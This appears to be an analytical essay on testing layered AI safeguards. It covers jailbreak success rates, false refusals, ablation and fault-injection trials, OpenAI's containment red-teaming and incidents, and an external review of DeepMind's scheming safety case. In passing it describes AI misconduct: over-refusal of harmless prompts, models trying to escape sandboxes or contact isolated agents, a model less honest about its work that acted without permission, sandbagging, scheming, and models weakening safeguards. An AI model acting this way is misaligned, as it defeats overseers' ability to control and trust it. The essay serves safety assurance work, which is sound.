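Safeguards also block harmless requests, and their interactions are easier to see in these refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the Vicuna system 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts triggered at least one refusal. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the composed estimate was a 90% refusal rate, but the assembled system refused 99.5%.

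This probably happens because the added instruction and the majority vote change the model's input or how it answers, so later safeguards receive different inputs than they did in their own trials. Chance in the search can't explain it, since the harmless prompts were fixed and the first result was identical in all three runs.

The seven safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks and the guard model alone let through 3.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts, and adding the other six safeguards more than tripled that number. A developer who looked only at attacks would miss the extra refusals and might think all seven safeguards were worth having.

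### When a layer's score depends on the test

When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the measurements with a second automated method, 19% of attempts got past the guard model, up from 3%. The second method made about a thirtieth as many tries per behaviour, so extra effort can't explain the higher success rate. The difference must come from the kind of prompts the method produced.

With no safeguard, the second method succeeded on 22% of behaviours, so the guard model hardly helped against it. The added instruction was the best safeguard against this method, cutting its success rate to 7%, but had been useless against the first method, which succeeded on 75% of behaviours despite it. A developer who tested with only one method would have kept a layer that did little against the other.

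A team therefore shouldn't combine rates from different kinds of test. If the two layers fail independently, the guard model and the instruction together would let through about 2.3% in the first test and 1.4% in the second. Taking each layer's better figure gives 0.2%, far below what either test supports.

A change of this size would use up much of the safety margin in the invented system. If C's miss rate rose by the same factor as the guard model's, from 2% to about 13%, the joint miss rate would be 0.0006 even with perfect independence, compared with a limit of 0.001.

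The experiment tested only single prompts, not longer conversations, on two small, outdated models, and most of its safeguards were weak. It gives no correction factor that a developer could apply to a modern system with strong layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards sometimes fail, and they leave open how to measure shared failures among safeguards that rarely fail.

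### Trials between the two extremes

The Google Testing Blog warns against an "hourglass" of many unit tests and many end-to-end tests with few or none in between. A safety team that considers only component and end-to-end trials may end up with the same gap, which four trial designs can fill.

| Trial | Premise it can refute | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run two layers on the same attempts | The two fail independently | Whether they interfere once connected |
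| Remove one layer from the system | The layer adds protection | Whether its own judgment provides that protection |
| Test a layer as if earlier ones had failed | The layer holds up by itself | How often the earlier layers fail |
| Inject a fault | The system copes with that fault | How often the fault occurs |

Running B and C on the same thousand attempts is enough to distinguish independence (about one joint miss) from the correlation that breaks the safety claim (about ten). If the team treats four or more joint misses as a refutation, it will wrongly reject independent layers about 2% of the time and detect the dangerous correlation about 99% of the time. It can save effort by running C first and giving B only the attempts that C missed, which should number about 20.

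For 16 of the 19 layered defences sampled in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), the contribution of the parts was measured by removing or isolating them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a typical design, which switches off one safety layer at a time and records how much each safety metric worsens. The paper leaves the full study for future work. The test software also has no switch for one of the layers, which the database enforces.

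Removing one layer from a three-layer system leaves a working pair, so the trial also tests how those two layers behave when connected. If the layers miss independently, the joint miss rate should be ten to fifty times higher with two layers than with three, which makes it easier to measure.

Testing a system with one layer removed can mislead. If B and C miss exactly the same attempts, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both would leave only A, which misses 10% of attempts. A team should therefore remove one redundant layer at a time and test again before removing the next.

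*Deletion Is Not Substitution* describes the other danger, which arises when a stage sees only the traffic that earlier stages send it. Suppose the earlier stages pass on 100 requests, 98 of them attacks, and the final classifier blocks all 98. Without the classifier, all 98 get through, so it seems to be responsible for stopping them. But a stage that blocked everything it received would also stop all 98, with only two false alarms. The remedy is to pair removal with constant substitution, which replaces the stage with one that always gives the same verdict. In the gateway tested there, even a much stronger classifier barely changed the system's output, because of the stage's position.

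Some trials assume that the earlier layers have already been defeated. Yang treated the agent as compromised and tested whether rules and judges caught the dangerous actions it proposed. Such trials are realistic because researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines stage by stage, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note. A developer who claims that layer C would still protect users if layers A and B failed needs a trial of this kind.

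The results don't automatically provide the conditional miss rates that the safety argument needs. To measure those, the team has to test B on attempts that actually got past A, and C on attempts that got past both. If A and B are independent, collecting 149 attempts that beat both takes about 29,800 attempts (149/0.005), nearly as many as the 30,000 needed for an end-to-end trial. Switching A and B off gives the team 149 attempts to test C on immediately, but those attempts may not resemble the ones that would have beaten A and B.

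**Fault injection** means introducing faults deliberately and watching what follows. Engineers use it for faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. For example, a team could cut off the server that runs B and see whether the system refuses requests or lets them through unchecked. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) sets a pass criterion for such trials, called containment, which requires the system to detect the fault, respond suitably, and still produce a final output that meets the stated requirements. If the system fails, the recorded sequence of events shows where the fault entered and which step first broke a requirement, so fault injection also locates faults well.

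The trial shows what happens once a fault occurs, but the team has to find out elsewhere how often the fault occurs. Suppose that outages of a shared server affect 0.2% of harmful attempts, and that the safety claim fails if the share of harmful attempts that get through reaches just over 0.09%. If all three layers fail in every injected outage, outages alone let through 0.2% and the claim fails. If harmful attempts get through in only a quarter of the outages, the rate is 0.05% and the claim holds.

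*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) shows how narrow a careful trial of this type can be. The trial fixes in advance the actions that a language model proposes, then terminates processes and introduces input and output errors at chosen points in the software that runs the agent. Because the proposals stay the same, a difference in outcome can be traced to the safeguards. For the same reason, the trial gives no evidence about the model's reasoning or its resistance to malicious instructions.

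### The two-stage workflow

In the earlier round of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommended that a team use pair trials to choose layers that seldom fail together, then run end-to-end trials on the assembled system before deploying it. Only the end-to-end trials supply a miss rate for the safety case. Yang endorses this workflow and advises choosing layers that work by different mechanisms, since a layer's own accuracy doesn't predict what it will add to the system.

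The revised study casts doubt on the first stage. No pair stood out from the baseline, so Alotaibi and Ahmed now conclude that a designer can't use pair results from a sample of this size to identify which safeguards are near-substitutes. They keep the second stage without reservation.

This conflicts with Yang less than it seems. Yang compared two very different mechanisms, written rules and language-model judges, on a fixed set of actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran separate searches against safeguards that all surrounded one model, and several of those safeguards barely acted. Pair trials can probably reveal a large difference in mechanism, such as the one between rules and judges, but shouldn't be trusted to rank layers with similar correlations.

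Good results for pairs are also weak evidence about larger groups. Suppose trials showed that each pair among A, B and C was exactly independent. The joint miss rate of all three could still be anywhere from zero to 0.001, the rate at which B and C fail together. At the top of that range, the joint rate would be ten times the product of the three individual miss rates and equal to the limit, so the safety claim would hold with no margin.

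Choosing layers for their diversity can increase false refusals. Layers that make different mistakes about attacks may also make different mistakes about harmless requests, so each refuses some that the others would allow. In the Vicuna system, the layers' false refusals overlapped, which kept the composed estimate at 60%, whereas independent refusals would have given 81%. A team should therefore record false refusals in both stages.

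Reusing attempts from the first stage can also bias the second. Suppose six candidate pairs each let through 2% of attempts, and the team tests each pair with 100 attempts. If the results are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one pair lets nothing through, and the team will choose that one. Using fresh attempts in the second stage removes this bias.

Finally, the system tested has to match the one in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards as a different system if their order changes. The model version can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered. A team that doesn't log this field may not know which system it has measured.

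When a version changes, repeating the second stage is more urgent than repeating the first. In Yang's repeat with fixed versions, the miss rates changed much more than the pattern of overlap did. The team may therefore be able to keep its choice of layers, but it needs a new end-to-end measurement.

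## What have developers and outside reviewers chosen to test?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published enough about their testing for outsiders to compare it with these principles. OpenAI has chosen many of its trials in response to incidents. DeepMind built a safety case on evaluations of two abilities, and a team of outside reviewers later chose which parts of the case to challenge.

### The assumption that failed at Hugging Face

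Before July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its most capable models and on its leading reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI said in August that it had considered these the highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run that used tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which seems to belong to neither group.

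Safeguards were reduced for that evaluation, so the argument that it was safe rested mostly on isolation. Two assumptions about how the layers combine proved false. The clearer failure was the assumption that every harmful path passes through every layer, but the assumption that the layers are independent also failed.

A team that ranks workloads by how dangerous they seem can miss this kind of fault. Suppose the team with the invented system switches off layers A and B for an evaluation. Layer C is now the only protection, so its Birnbaum importance rises from 0.005 to 1, although C hasn't changed. Testing C in that configuration is therefore much more urgent than testing it in the finished product.

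After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and it reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also began investing in automated attacks, run by its own models, to test the boundaries of its research systems continuously. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, which makes sense if later decisions depend on the evidence from that work.

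In July 2026, OpenAI described testing new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. Like the later replay of the Hugging Face activity, this trial of a repair probably took little effort, and it has the same limits.

### Which layers OpenAI tests at each stage

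At each stage between research and release, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient, and a model must pass a safety review before it can advance. During the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and red-teams it continuously. According to OpenAI's November account, its most capable models work in teams and try to get online, break through security barriers or contact agents that OpenAI wants to keep apart from them.

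Containment is a good target because the safety argument relies heavily on it at that stage. The attacks also test the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network boundary end to end, so OpenAI doesn't have to assume that the three fail independently. Repeating the attacks matters because engineers keep changing the system, and a boundary that held last month may have a new fault in its settings.

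The red-teaming is less informative about the four layers together. If no model escapes, OpenAI has evidence that containment works, but not that monitoring would catch an escape. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow. More capable models are presumably also better at escaping, so an increase in capability could weaken containment and monitoring at once. A developer could test this with little extra work by leaving the monitors running during the attacks, without warning the staff on duty, and recording what happens after each escape.

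OpenAI depends more on alignment before release, and a trial of that layer led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI held the model back, although it could have argued that blocking and monitoring would make up for these problems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users, so safety may not have been the only reason.

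### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and investigating misalignment incidents. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Several of the guidelines are relevant to the composition assumptions.

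| Assumption | Relevant guideline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | Red-team the sandboxes, the systems that host them and the outer boundary | Whether a model that escapes also evades monitoring |
| Every path passes through every layer | Red-team every service the model could touch in training | Paths that exist only after training |
| No layer weakens another | Keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders | Whether other parts of training still teach concealment |
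| Miss rates hold in deployment and against adaptation | Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block progress | Recognition that a model doesn't reveal |
| An alarm leads to action in time | Alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | Whether people and software do this in a real emergency |

The guidelines on graders and on alarms are design rules that may make the system safer, but only a trial can refute the assumption that they work. The guideline on recognising tests is worth testing early, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test reduces the power of many other trials.

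OpenAI recommends red-teaming with checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in training. Existing models may all be less capable than the model that has to be contained, and using checkpoints as attackers partly solves this problem. The trial is itself dangerous because it has a new and poorly understood model attack its own containment, so OpenAI makes it subject to a safety analysis.

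The incident of 20 September, a week before the guidelines appeared, had already shown that the assumption about alarms was wrong. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), OpenAI had expected the system to stop the run automatically, but it didn't, and it was unclear whether staff were supposed to stop it by hand. A replay that ends with the alert can't expose either fault, but a staged alarm probably could have exposed both, with far less disruption than the 11-day halt that followed.

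According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's central switch, Control Room, now works within the infrastructure that runs the models, so research jobs no longer need their own means of shutdown. This removes many places where a shutdown could fail, but it also makes every job depend on one switch. A drill that tests the switch therefore matters more than a drill of any one job's shutdown did before.

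thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that full implementation would put developers far ahead of current practice.

### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

DeepMind's case, published in 2025, concerns its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. It argues from lack of ability instead of stacked safeguards, so it has no miss rates to multiply. The argument has two steps:

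1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

In April, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six-person team spent about four person-months on the review. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The closest comparison the reviewers knew of was METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports.

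The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, brainstormed ways in which an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, and worked out four of these in detail. Finally, they listed possible counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate, and developed the three most promising. In these, they challenged DeepMind's use of evaluations, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about the organisation and its processes.

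Barrett had earlier helped propose the formula for scoring defeaters, but the review's list of steps doesn't include it. The reviewers used judgment to choose their targets, looking for parts that the argument depended on heavily. Their choice of the first step is easy to defend. Suppose a reader is 60% confident in that step and, for each of the two abilities, 80% confident that the model lacks it. If the two doubts are independent, there is a 96% chance that the model lacks at least one ability, and confidence in the whole argument is about 58%. Perfect evaluations would raise this only to 60%, whereas establishing the first step would raise it to 96%.

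The reviewers tested that step by looking for cases in which people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary controls failed to stop a change from reaching a powerful system.

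These examples count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, since both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Searching for historical counterexamples was still a sensible trial to run early, because it requires no access to the model and one good example can refute a general claim.

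The first reading revealed even more for the effort. It raised many of the doubts that the reviewers later elaborated and showed that the case was incomplete. With closer contact with DeepMind, they note, they might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information before doing more work, which would have followed the least-cost order. They continued because they were giving a single response to a published document, and they spent some of their time reconstructing analyses that DeepMind hadn't published.

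The case also depends on safeguards more than its structure suggests, because DeepMind compares the model with supervised employees and so relies partly on human oversight working. The reviewers object that AI systems can act faster and at greater scale than employees, are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and may produce more than people can check.

### Why the evaluations were weak confirmation

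The reviewers asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks represented the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and how far poor results would carry over to deployment. They then graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment, which the safety case depends on. Their findings for the other ability followed the same pattern.

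The reviewers had several reasons for this. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The situational awareness tasks covered a narrow range, and the stealth tasks overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would have. DeepMind also hadn't specified what tools or accumulated context the model would have once deployed. A capable model could therefore have done badly for reasons that wouldn't apply in deployment.

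Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without dangerous stealth abilities fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has them in deployment fails 60% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe in this respect by only 1.6. More tasks of the same kind would barely help, because whatever hid the abilities in the first tasks would probably hide them in the others. Sandbagging could also make both sets of evaluations misleading at once, much as a common cause can make two layers fail together.

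The reviewers did not publish such numbers in their main findings because they considered the probabilities too subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was over whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did the weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. Reviewers in a similar position may get more from a rough ranking of doubts than from a full value-of-information calculation.

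Two features of the review probably made its verdict harsher. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument and some of its possible defeaters unusually clearly, which made the criticism possible.

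### Developers' reasons for their choices

The reviewers say DeepMind's case did not analyse how critical each claim was or how much confidence each claim needed. They recommend that developers at least say which parts they consider weakest, and that outsiders form their own view before reading the developers' answer.

OpenAI explains some of its priorities, mostly in terms of danger. It first monitored the workloads it thought riskiest, and in August it applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work. It later proposed common industry standards that would require developers to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom, the criteria at the first such level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. That makes the assumption that people can monitor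 the model more doubtful, which is a reason to test it. But it doesn't show whether the safety argument depends more on this assumption than on others, or whether this one costs less to test.

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing trials by threat model, an account of who or what might cause harm and how. This approach ties each trial to a harm people care about, and a team can start before it has written a full safety argument. DeepMind's framework evaluates dangerous capabilities under three headings: misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. The reviewers point out that harms can fall between such headings, for example when a person misuses a model that is also scheming. A threat model alone also doesn't show which composition assumption a trial would test.

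The reviewers' own analysis combines the two approaches by starting from a route to severe harm and then listing the safety systems whose failure could lead to it. Some of their routes begin with a model that weakens the developer's safeguards, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, which creates an opening for its successor. This is relevant because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and sees this as a way for monitoring, alignment and security to keep pace with capability. But if the same model helps to run all three, its blind spots could cause them to fail together.

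Time is another constraint. The reviewers needed three months for one round of comments, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor. A larger team might be faster, but the reviewers leave open whether a much quicker cycle is possible. Delay also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It argues that common standards would let developers take more precautions without falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

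Confidentiality is probably the best argument against publishing a detailed ranking of trials, since a list of the weakest assumptions would also help attackers. The reviewers accept that developers may need to restrict some information for security or commercial reasons, but ask them to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. A developer could treat its ranking the same way, by publishing the method and showing the list to outside reviewers after they have made their own.
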